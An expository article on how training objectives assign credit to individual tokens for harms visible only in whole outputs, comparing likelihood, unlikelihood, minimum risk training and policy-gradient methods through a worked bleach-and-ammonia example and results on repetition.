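# Credit assignment for harms that appear only in whole outputs: token-level and sequence-level training compared

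## How training objectives assign credit to tokens

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Training adjusts those probabilities. To make some kind of output rarer, developers have to turn a judgement about a text into changes at particular tokens. This problem is called credit assignment, and it involves deciding how much each token contributed to a result, and so how strongly training should change its probability.

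Suppose a user asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner and the model answers, "Mix the bleach with the ammonia." Each word is harmless, and bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaners to recommend, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. This is a whole-output harm, which a reader can judge only from the complete output in its context, not from any token alone. With a slur, by contrast, a reader can usually point to the harmful word.

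Here the harm comes from a combination of words. Repetition is a milder fault of the same kind, since the words in a repeated phrase are as ordinary as they were the first time. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when their model always chose the most likely next token, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text.

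Other harms depend on how an output relates to its context. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a translation system trained on medical text that turned a German line about not listening to those who deny the truth into "Do not drive or use machines". That sentence would be good advice in a medicine leaflet, but it is wrong as a translation of the German line.

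Still other harms depend on how a completion develops. Repeating words from a copyrighted novel becomes copying when the passage runs to five hundred words rather than five. A bad start can also lead to a bad continuation. Wang and Sennrich found that, on unfamiliar kinds of text, their system gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than a random sentence of the same length only at the first few positions. After that it gave both about the same probability, so a wrong opening was unlikely to be penalized later. These sources of harm overlap. For example, "Mix the bleach with the ammonia" is harmless as an answer to "What should I never do?"

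### The probability of a whole output

For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Because the next-token probabilities add up to one at every step, their products add up to one over all complete outputs, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out. A model that predicts token by token therefore already defines a probability for every whole output. The probability of "ammonia" after "Mix the bleach with the" is a separate quantity from its probability after "Wipe the windows with". In principle a model could make the dangerous sentence as rare as one likes by lowering the probability in the bleach context and leaving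 the window context alone.

Maximum likelihood training, the standard way to train on existing text, minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ML}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The token losses in likelihood training sum to the negative log-probability of the whole text, so describing the training as token-level needs qualification. The objective does not include a score for the output, and it gives every token of every training text a weight of one. The alternatives at each position lose probability only because the total must stay at one, and the loss does not distinguish dangerous alternatives from merely clumsy ones.

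Credit assignment problems come from the labels that developers put on tokens, training on fixed text, and parameters that all contexts share. Factorisation into tokens does not cause these problems by itself.

### Labels, fixed text and shared parameters

To make something less likely, one can mark the unwanted tokens and push them down. Welleck and colleagues call this unlikelihood training. With $C_t$ for the set of unwanted tokens at position $t$ and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

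$$\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big).$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary likelihood. The other term grows without limit as the probability of an unwanted token approaches one. The formula does not specify which tokens belong in $C_t$, so the developer assigns credit by choosing them before training starts. Marking only "ammonia" after "Mix the bleach with the" locates the harm fairly precisely, whereas marking every token of the sentence also penalises "Mix" and "the", which did not cause the harm and which the model needs elsewhere.

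Lowering one token also raises others. In the gradient analysis by Welleck and colleagues, when $\lambda=1$ and one unwanted token holds more than half the probability, the update raises every other token in the vocabulary, not only the correct one. This includes any token for another chemical that reacts badly with bleach.

Training on fixed text creates a separate difficulty. In likelihood training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) still describes it as the standard set-up for next-token prediction. When the model generates text, it must continue from its own earlier tokens, some of which may be wrong. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Welleck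 and colleagues acknowledge that unlikelihood training on a fixed corpus has the same limit, because it penalises tokens only in contexts that occur in the training data. A penalty on "ammonia" after one recorded sentence may not carry over when the model itself begins with "For tough stains, combine equal parts".

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. Some think the accumulation of errors explains less than is commonly believed, and Wang and Sennrich themselves concluded that the importance of exposure bias varies considerably between datasets.

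Shared parameters pose a harder problem. The chain rule treats the probabilities of "ammonia" in two contexts as separate numbers, but the same network computes both, so a training step that lowers one will usually change the other. Even a label on exactly the right token can therefore make the model worse at giving advice about cleaning windows. This applies to every objective discussed here, including those that score whole outputs. The closest thing to a remedy is to include harmless uses of the word in the training data as well, so that training on them counteracts the unwanted change.

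### Scoring complete outputs

The alternative is to leave the tokens unlabelled and score the finished text. In minimum risk training (MRT), which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation systems, a loss $\Delta(y)$ rates each complete output, and training lowers the expected loss, or risk:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y).$$

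The loss doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be any function of the text, such as a translation metric, a toxicity classifier or a human's mark out of ten. Shen and colleagues give an example with three possible translations, whose losses are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3 (lower is better). The risk is −0.50 when the model gives the best translation a probability of 0.2 and the worst 0.5, and it falls to −0.83 when those probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.1.

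A real model has far too many possible outputs to sum over. Shen and colleagues therefore drew up to 100 samples from the model, added the reference translation, and renormalised the probabilities within that candidate set $S$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\,\Delta(y),\qquad q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weighting favors more probable candidates. At $\alpha=1$ the candidates keep their relative probabilities, and near zero they all count almost equally. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 samples and $\alpha=0.005$. At that setting, a candidate whose log-probability is 20 lower than another's gets only about a tenth less weight, even though it is hundreds of millions of times less probable.

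The gradient shows where the credit goes. Differentiating the risk gives $\sum_{y\in S} q(y)\,\Delta(y)\,\nabla\log q(y)$, and from the definition of $q$,

$$\nabla\log q(y)=\alpha\Big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\sum_{y'\in S}q(y')\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\Big).$$

*MLE-guided parameter search for task loss minimization in neural sequence modeling* (2020) sets out these steps. Substitute, collect the terms that belong to each candidate, and write $\bar\Delta=\sum_{y\in S} q(y)\Delta(y)$ for the candidates' average loss:

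$$\nabla\tilde{\mathcal R}=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\,\big(\Delta(y)-\bar\Delta\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient weights each candidate's $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ by that candidate's loss minus the average loss. Training steps against this gradient, so candidates with above-average loss become less probable and those with below-average loss become more probable. By the chain rule of probability, $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, so every token in a candidate receives the same weight.

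Reinforcement learning arrives at nearly the same place from another direction. It treats the model as a policy that takes actions, and maximises the expected reward $R(x,y)$ of sampled outputs. The policy gradient, in its basic form known as REINFORCE, is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big(\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

The baseline $b(x)$ estimates the expected reward for this prompt, and the advantage, $R-b$, is how much better or worse the output did than expected. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that the baseline's contribution to that average is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. A good baseline only makes the gradient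 estimates less noisy.

If $R=-\Delta$ and the baseline is the average reward, the two gradients have the same form. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls MRT a special case of the policy gradient, which holds for the full risk. With sampled candidates the match is close but inexact, because renormalising within $S$ means that training no longer optimises the expected reward, as *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out. At a very small $\alpha$, the weights $q$ are nearly equal, and the update on freshly sampled candidates is, up to a constant, almost the leave-one-out method that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) recommend for today's language models in *Back to Basics*. That method samples several outputs for a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others.

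Both versions score each response relative to the others in its group. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes that if every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, "even if every response is unsafe". In that work, the model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts but began to learn when the set grew to 1,000. Groups with identical rewards are a plausible explanation, although the experimenters did not count them. Graded scores cause a different problem, because the least dangerous of eight dangerous answers scores above the mean and training makes it more likely.

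MRT's loss also does nothing to keep the candidates' total probability up, because $q$ depends only on how probable they are relative to each other. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, found that adding the reference translation to the candidates could destabilise training for this reason. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything, with the reference slightly more probable than the rest, so they left the reference out.

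### How one score reaches individual tokens

It may look as if a single score for the whole output gives up on credit assignment. "Mix", "the" and "ammonia" all receive the same penalty, just as they would from a developer who marked the whole sentence. The difference appears over many samples. "Mix" also begins plenty of good answers, where it receives a positive advantage, and "ammonia" after "Mix the bleach with the" begins almost none. Averaged over everything the model might write, the weight on a token works out as

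$$A(y_t)=\mathbb E\big(R\mid x,y_{<t},y_t\big)-\mathbb E\big(R\mid x,y_{<t}\big),$$

the expected reward once the model has chosen that token, minus the expected reward just before. This is a sensible definition of credit, and it comes out of the policy gradient without anyone labelling a token. It also changes as the model changes. At the start "bleach" carries some blame, because the model tends to follow it with "ammonia". Once the model has learned to write "water" there instead, the blame on "bleach" fades.

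That is only the average result, and training uses a handful of samples. In any one sample, the tokens that did not contribute to the harm get the full penalty, and longer outputs contain more of these tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes token-level credit as unsolved when a long completion gets one final reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, calls the equal advantage for every token crude but workable for shorter outputs. When a software agent acts over dozens of turns, one wrong step early on brings the same penalty to all the correct steps after it.

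Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a second network to predict the eventual reward from each partial output, and so gives each token its own advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary for ordinary chat replies, because the only true reward comes at the end. In their experiments, a plain policy gradient using the reward of the full output beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate. Those experiments tested summaries and the general quality of replies, so they don't show whether the result holds when one clause in a long answer causes all the harm.

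Zhang also gives a stricter notion of credit, in which a token is replaced with another, the model continues from there, and the new output's score is compared with the original's. The credit a token receives therefore depends on the replacement and on how the model continues. "Ammonia" receives all the blame if the replacement is "water", but hardly any if it is "vinegar", which also reacts with bleach to give a toxic gas. When a harm lies in a combination, there may be no single correct way to divide the blame among the tokens, only a division relative to a stated alternative.

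### Three differences that comparisons mix up

Papers often report that a sequence-level objective beat a token-level one, but the two usually differed in more than one way. The objectives can differ in the size of the unit that gets a score or label, in whether the text is on-policy (written by the current model) or fixed, and in the quality of the scorer (the classifier, metric or reward model that rates the text).

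| Objective | Unit scored or labelled | Text | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Each token, weight one | Fixed | None; the text counts as correct |
| Token-level unlikelihood | Marked tokens | Fixed | A rule or an annotator |
| "Sequence-level" unlikelihood of Welleck and colleagues | Marked tokens | The model's own | A rule that finds repeats |
| Minimum risk training | Complete output | Usually the model's own | A metric or classifier |
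| Policy gradient with one reward | Complete output | The model's own | A metric, classifier or reward model |

The terms "token-level" and "sequence-level" do not reliably show how a method assigns credit. Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level unlikelihood training uses the model's own continuations but still penalises tokens one by one. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "token-level objective" for a method that gives the whole response one reward and varies only the correction for out-of-date samples by token. For credit assignment, an objective is sequence-level if it depends on a score for the complete output, so this method is sequence-level.

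Ranzato and colleagues nearly separated the effect of scoring words or whole sequences from the effect of training on reference text or the model's own. They compared likelihood training, their own sequence-level method, and an intermediate method that sometimes feeds the model its own predicted words but keeps the word-by-word loss. In German–English translation, the scores on BLEU, a metric that counts short word sequences shared with a reference, were 17.74 for likelihood training, 20.12 for the intermediate method and 20.73 for the sequence-level method. About four fifths of the gain came without any score for the whole sentence. In summarisation, the intermediate method did worse than likelihood training (12.18 against 13.01 on ROUGE-2, a similar metric based on word pairs), while the sequence-level method reached 16.22. The intermediate method is an imperfect control because its target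 words still come from the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

Edunov and colleagues ran a cleaner test of on-policy text by using the same loss and scorer while varying when the candidates were generated. Their token-level baseline scored 32.21 BLEU. Adding minimum risk training (MRT) raised the score to 32.85 when candidates were regenerated at every step, and to 32.44 when they were generated once, before training. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore depended on regenerating the candidates, though generating them in advance gave 26 times the throughput.

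Staleness also matters because learning correctly from an older model version's outputs requires reweighting each output by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That ratio is the product of the ratios for its individual tokens. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual practice of reweighting token by token is a first-order approximation to this, valid only while the two versions are close. If each of 500 tokens has become 2 per cent more probable, the true ratio is about 20,000, but the first-order estimate is 11.

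The results of sequence-level training depend on the scorer. Ranzato and colleagues trained the same summarisation system with a sequence-level objective on two metrics. It scored 9.32 on BLEU when trained on BLEU, but only 5.80 when trained on ROUGE-2, below the 8.16 from plain likelihood training. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* notes that BLEU also marks down good sentences that use different words from the reference. Similarly, if a toxicity classifier scores complete outputs but reacts to "ammonia" wherever it occurs, training on that score will still make the word rarer in advice about cleaning windows.

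## A worked example: two harmless words that are harmful together

In 2023 a user asked an AI recipe generator for something made from water, bleach and ammonia. It gave a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that produced a deadly gas (Michigan Public, 2024). A model small enough to work through by hand can fail in the same way.

The model in this example writes two words of cleaning advice, first "bleach" or "soap" and then "ammonia" or "water". Only bleach with ammonia counts as harmful, because the two give off chloramine gas when mixed, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations*. Each option starts with a probability of 0.5, so each of the four pairs, including the harmful one, makes up a quarter of the model's outputs.

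### How much each word adds to the expected harm

The probability of "bleach" is $p$, the probability of "ammonia" after "bleach" is $q$, and the probability of "ammonia" after "soap" is $r$. The expected harm is the probability of the one harmful pair, "bleach" followed by "ammonia", which is $H=pq$.

Training changes these probabilities through logits, the raw scores that a network gives to its options before converting them into probabilities. With two options, a small increase in one option's logit raises its probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase. The gradient of the expected harm on each logit is therefore

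$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_{\text{bleach}}}=p(1-p)\,q=0.125,\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_{\text{ammonia after bleach}}}=p\,q(1-q)=0.125,\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_{\text{ammonia after soap}}}=0.$$

"Bleach" and "ammonia" get equal blame. Writing "bleach" raises the chance of harm from 0.25 to 0.5, and adding "ammonia" raises it from 0.5 to 1. The second increase is twice as large, but the model has the chance to write "ammonia" after "bleach" in only half its outputs, so the two effects cancel.

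### The same credit from individual samples

A policy gradient method works only from sampled outputs and their scores, without using the formula for $H$. If each safe pair gets a reward of 1 and the harmful pair gets 0, the average reward at the start is 0.75. With this average as the baseline, the harmful pair has an advantage of −0.75 and each safe pair has an advantage of +0.25.

Every word in a sample gets that sample's advantage as its weight. The gradient on the word's logit is the advantage times (1 − the word's probability). At a probability of 0.5, this is half the advantage, and the gradient on the logit of the word the model didn't choose is minus half the advantage.

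| Sampled output | Advantage | Push on "bleach" | Push on "ammonia" after "bleach" | Push on "ammonia" after "soap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bleach, ammonia | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| bleach, water | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| soap, ammonia | +0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| soap, water | +0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

The averages are the three earlier gradients with the sign reversed, because the method increases reward, whereas the formula measured harm. No single row gives the right answer. The sample "bleach, water" wrongly makes "bleach" more likely, even though the word raises the risk. The sample "soap, ammonia" makes "ammonia" more likely after "soap", and only the sample "soap, water" cancels that out.

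This uniform weighting assigns credit wrongly in each sample but correctly on average, so its drawback is noise. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls it a "fundamental credit assignment failure", but the paper's results fit this account. When Mishra and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems, it learned faster with larger groups of samples per problem, which they attribute to better estimates.

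Without the baseline, the variance of the push on "bleach" from sample to sample would be 5.5 times as large.

Knowing the exact expected reward after each partial output would remove the rest of the noise on "bleach". The expected reward is 0.75 before the model writes anything, 0.5 after "bleach", 1 after "soap" and 0 after "bleach, ammonia". If each word's credit is the change in expected reward at that word, the bad sample's −0.75 splits into −0.25 for "bleach" and −0.5 for "ammonia". Each of the four samples then pushes "bleach" by exactly −0.125.

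The second network in PPO has to learn those expected rewards, and its errors introduce bias. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off. If the network still predicts 0.75 after "bleach", "bleach" gets no blame and "ammonia" gets the full −0.75. More samples will not correct this error until the network's predictions improve.

Penalising every token of a bad output equally can be good enough when there are plenty of samples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on its own wrong answers to mathematics problems, with the same penalty on every token. It then solved 94.0 per cent of the test problems on a single attempt, against 93.9 per cent after GRPO training on both right and wrong answers. The model could already solve 94.5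 per cent in its "thinking" mode, so the training mostly had to bring out an ability it already had.

### When the harmful continuation becomes rare

Suppose training has lowered the probability of "ammonia" after "bleach" to 0.01 and changed nothing else. "Bleach" is now nearly always safe, and the gradient of expected harm on its logit falls from 0.125 to $0.5\times0.5\times0.01=0.0025$.

By contrast, unlikelihood training on a stored copy of the harmful text, with both words marked, pushes each marked token's logit down by an amount equal to the token's probability. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this gradient in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*. "Ammonia" therefore gets a push of only 0.01, while "bleach" still gets 0.5, which is 200 times what the expected harm warrants. The training keeps making "bleach" less likely even though "ammonia"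 is already so unlikely that the two words rarely appear together.

Most of the difference comes from training on the model's own outputs rather than from whole-output scoring. Suppose the model writes its own outputs and we apply the unlikelihood penalty only to the harmful ones. Harmful outputs now make up 0.5 per cent of the total, so the average push on "bleach" is $0.005\times0.5=0.0025$, the same value we got from the expected harm.

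| Source of the downward push | "bleach", $q=0.5$ | "ammonia" after "bleach", $q=0.5$ | "bleach", $q=0.01$ | "ammonia" after "bleach", $q=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.00495 |
| Unlikelihood on a stored harmful text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood on the model's own harmful outputs | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

The penalty on "bleach" fades because training is on-policy, so the penalty is applied less often as the model produces the harmful pair less often. The exact match at 0.0025 occurs only because $p=0.5$. If "bleach" had a probability of 0.9, unlikelihood training on the model's own outputs would push it down nine times as hard as the expected harm warrants.

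Scoring the whole output does change how the blame divides between the words. With a reward of −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the policy gradient pushes each word of a harmful sample down by one minus its probability, whereas unlikelihood training pushes it down by the probability itself. When "ammonia" has a probability of only 0.01 but is still sampled, the policy gradient pushes it down by 0.99 and unlikelihood training by 0.01, so the values in the last column of the table differ by a factor of about 100.

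A third continuation brings out a further difference. After "bleach", let the model choose between "ammonia" (0.5), "vinegar" (0.3), which is also dangerous with bleach, and "water" (0.2). A penalty on a sampled word raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, as Zhu and colleagues show. Penalising one "ammonia" sample thus raises the logit of "vinegar" by 0.3 and that of "water" by only 0.2, under either method. (Under unlikelihood training, this push on the other words contains the factor $p/(1-p)$ for the penalised word. Mu and colleagues warn that it reaches 99 at a probability of 0.99, but the other words then share a probability of only 0.01, so their combined push is 0.99.)

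The "vinegar" samples then also get penalties. For the policy gradient, the average push once the model has written "bleach" is −0.10 on "ammonia", −0.06 on "vinegar" and +0.16 on "water". Unlikelihood training on the same samples gives −0.19, +0.06 and +0.13, so at first it suppresses the mixture of bleach and ammonia but makes the mixture of bleach and vinegar, which is also dangerous, more likely. The whole-output objective has an advantage here that on-policy text cannot explain, because both methods use the same samples.

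### Where training ends up

A correct gradient at the start of training doesn't determine how the final model behaves. If the four pairs are equally common in a corpus, a model trained on all of it by maximum likelihood writes "bleach" half the time. The simplest remedy is to delete the harmful pair and train on the rest. One of the three remaining pairs begins with "bleach", so $p$ becomes 1/3, $q$ becomes 0 and $r$ stays at 1/2.

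A reward for safe outputs does not by itself determine where training ends. A model that always answers "soap, water" has an average reward of 1, and so does any mixture of the three safe pairs. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this is true of every pass-or-fail reward that more than one output can satisfy. The result then depends on the route that training takes. In the example, the gradients on "bleach" and on "ammonia" after "bleach" start equal and stay equal, so $p$ and $q$ fall together. By the time harmful outputs are down to 1 per cent, both probabilities are 0.1, which makes "bleach" five times rarer than it was at the start, even though every gradient was exact.

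Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and grows as the new model favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the problem has a single best solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$.

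In the example, each safe pair ends up $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the harmful one. With $\beta=1$, 11 per cent of outputs are still harmful and "bleach" has a probability of 0.41. With $\beta=0.2$, the figures are 0.2 per cent and 0.335. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of "bleach" approaches 1/3. Dymetman proves in general that the best solution in this limit is the starting model with the failing outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. This is also the fully safe model closest to the starting model, with a divergence of 0.29 here, compared with 1.39 for always answering "soap, water".

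So a whole-output penalty with a vanishing KL term leads to the same model as deleting one text from the corpus. With only four texts, deletion takes less work. Scoring whole outputs is useful when the corpus doesn't contain the harmful combinations in a form that a developer could find and delete, as when a model combines two pieces of advice it learned separately.

Mixing likelihood and unlikelihood training leads somewhere else. Suppose the three safe texts get the likelihood loss, both words of the harmful text get the unlikelihood loss, and all four texts count equally. The loss on the opening word is

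$$-\log p-2\log(1-p)-\log(1-p),$$

where the terms come from the safe "bleach" text, the two "soap" texts and the penalty on "bleach". Its minimum is at $p=1/4$. With only two words to choose from, a penalty on "bleach" has the same effect as one more text that begins with "soap". If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the minimum moves to $1/(3+\lambda)$, so a weight of 10 makes "bleach" appear in one output in thirteen. The harm is zero at all of these settings, and the extra weight only removes good advice.

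The label on "bleach" causes this loss, so the developer can avoid it by marking only "ammonia". If the developer also leaves "bleach" in that text out of the training, $p$ returns to 1/3, and the three safe answers keep their relative frequencies. If the model instead learns "bleach" from that text in the ordinary way, $p$ stays at 1/2, "water" always follows, and the model recommends bleach as often as before. Which model is more faithful depends on what the developer wants to preserve.

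### Long outputs, shared parameters and faulty scorers

To measure the noise in long outputs, suppose each output also includes 100 wording choices that don't affect safety, each between two equally likely options. The correct credit for each choice is zero, but in any one sample each gets a push of 0.375 or 0.125, up or down. The squares of these errors add up to 150 times the total for the correct pushes on "bleach" and "ammonia", so it takes an average over 150 samples to make the two totals equal. Once $q$ has fallen to 0.01, it takes about 4,000 samples.

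Groups with identical rewards also become common as the harm becomes rare, and GRPO learns nothing from them. At the start, 10 per cent of groups of eight contain no harmful output, compared with 96 per cent at $q=0.01$.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports an effect of this kind in mathematics training with eight answers per question. The correct answers whose probability changed least tended to belong to questions where some wrong answers were partly right. Penalising a whole wrong answer apparently also held back the steps it shared with a correct one.

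The two-word model also has a separate logit for "ammonia" in each context, with no shared parameters. *ResRL* (2026) shows how an update in one context affects another through a real network's output layer, by an amount that depends in part on how similar the network's internal representations of the two contexts are. If these representations are vectors of length one with an inner product of 0.6, an update that changes the logit for "ammonia" after "bleach" also changes the logit for "ammonia" after "soap" by 60 per cent as much.

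In the extreme case, the model uses a single logit for both contexts. It can then be fully safe only if it never writes "bleach" or never writes "ammonia". Training with a whole-output penalty and a vanishing KL term removes the harm, but the model loses one of these harmless words, and the two options score equally. Maximum likelihood training on the three safe texts keeps both words, each with probability 1/3, so one output in nine is still harmful.

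Dymetman found a similar collapse in a model of three-token sequences. A sequence passed only if its last token matched its first, but each token could depend only on the one before it. At $\beta=0.1$, the trained model produced the same one of the nine valid sequences 97 per cent of the time.

Finally, the example has assumed a perfect scorer. If the scorer instead catches every harmful pair but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of "soap, ammonia" outputs, the error hardly matters at the start, because half of all "bleach" outputs are harmful. At $q=0.01$, however, the scorer flags 1 per cent of outputs that begin with "bleach" and 2.5 per cent of those that begin with "soap". Training now makes "bleach" more likely, although it is still the only opening that can lead to harm. At this $q$, that happens whenever the false-alarm rate on "soap, ammonia" exceeds 2 per cent. The threshold is proportional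 to $q$, so the scorer has to become more accurate as the harm becomes rarer.

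## Penalising every token of a toxic or repetitive passage

A word is a repeat only because of the words before it. Training against repetition is therefore a test of whether penalties on single tokens can remove a fault that no token has on its own. Repetition is also easy to detect automatically, so researchers tried unlikelihood training on repetition first and later applied the method to contradictions and toxic language.

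### Repeated phrases

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles. At each position in a training text, the basic version of their method marks every word that has already occurred, except the word that actually comes next. This needs no annotator, but it marks many words that would do no harm. In human text, 49 per cent of words had already appeared among the previous 128, so repeating an earlier word is often a good choice.

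The "sequence-level" version of the method uses the model's own writing. The model reads 50 words of an article and continues for 100 words, always choosing the most likely next word. The method then marks for a penalty each word that belongs to a phrase the text has already used. One continuation by the original model repeated "We're going to crash" over and over, and the method would mark every word from the second occurrence on. The loss is still a sum of penalties on single words, but whether a word is penalised depends on the surrounding text.

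Some words in a repeated phrase contribute more to the repetition than others. If the model writes "We're going to" a second time, the mistake is restarting the sentence, and "crash" is then the natural next word. Unlikelihood training pushes each word down in proportion to its probability, so it pushes hardest on the predictable words at the end of the phrase. Training on the model's own text limits the damage, because the penalties end once the model stops restarting the phrase.

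The table gives the share of four-word sequences in each continuation that repeat an earlier one. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so a lower score is better.

| Training (Welleck and colleagues) | Repeats, most likely word each time | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
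|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates, half of them on the original loss. Crowdworkers found continuations from the model trained at both the token and sequence levels more natural than the baseline's in 82 per cent of comparisons. They favoured the model with token-level training alone over the baseline in 57 per cent, a result that could be due to chance.

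Neither version uses whole-output scoring, so these numbers don't show that it works better. The two versions also differ in both the text they train on and the words they penalise. Welleck and colleagues found that penalising randomly chosen words in the model's own continuations was also effective, though less so than penalising the repeats, which suggests that the text matters a good deal. Almost half of a typical continuation was already repetition, so even random penalties often fell on repeated words.

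Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, repeated the comparison on the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Repeats fell from 50.9 to 33.9 per cent with token-level unlikelihood, and to 14.4 per cent when they added the sequence-level stage. They had to use a learning rate a tenth as large as for the other methods, because at the normal rate the model began to produce strings of unrelated words, with runs such as "blind blind blind".

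In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) gave each whole continuation a single reward, equal to one minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. They alternated policy gradient updates on this reward with unlikelihood and likelihood updates. On small GPT-2, repeats fell from 5.6 per cent with unlikelihood alone to between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, depending on the settings. They also tried rewarding each token according to whether its phrase was new or was repeated later, but one reward for the whole sequence worked best.

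The advantage of sequence-level training here depends on how the model picks its words. The figures above are for a model that always chooses the most likely token. When the model instead sampled from its eight most likely tokens, unlikelihood alone cut repeats to 0.8 per cent, and adding the reward made almost no difference. The reward without unlikelihood left 1.7 per cent. Lagutin and colleagues also computed the reward on the model's most likely continuation, because training on sampled ones worked less well. Blaming every token equally averages out to correct credit only over sampled outputs, so this averaging can't explain their result.

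Repetition is now much rarer in leading models, but *LZ Penalty*, a paper on a decoding method, documents a 2025 case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop inside the code editor Cursor. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes remedies that use no penalty. One leaves out the loss on any token that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, and another randomly hides repeated words from the model during training. According to the survey, experiments with the hiding method suggest that several older remedies worked because they also discouraged the model from learning the repetition in its training data. If that is right, exactly how training divides blame among tokens matters less for repetition than it seems.

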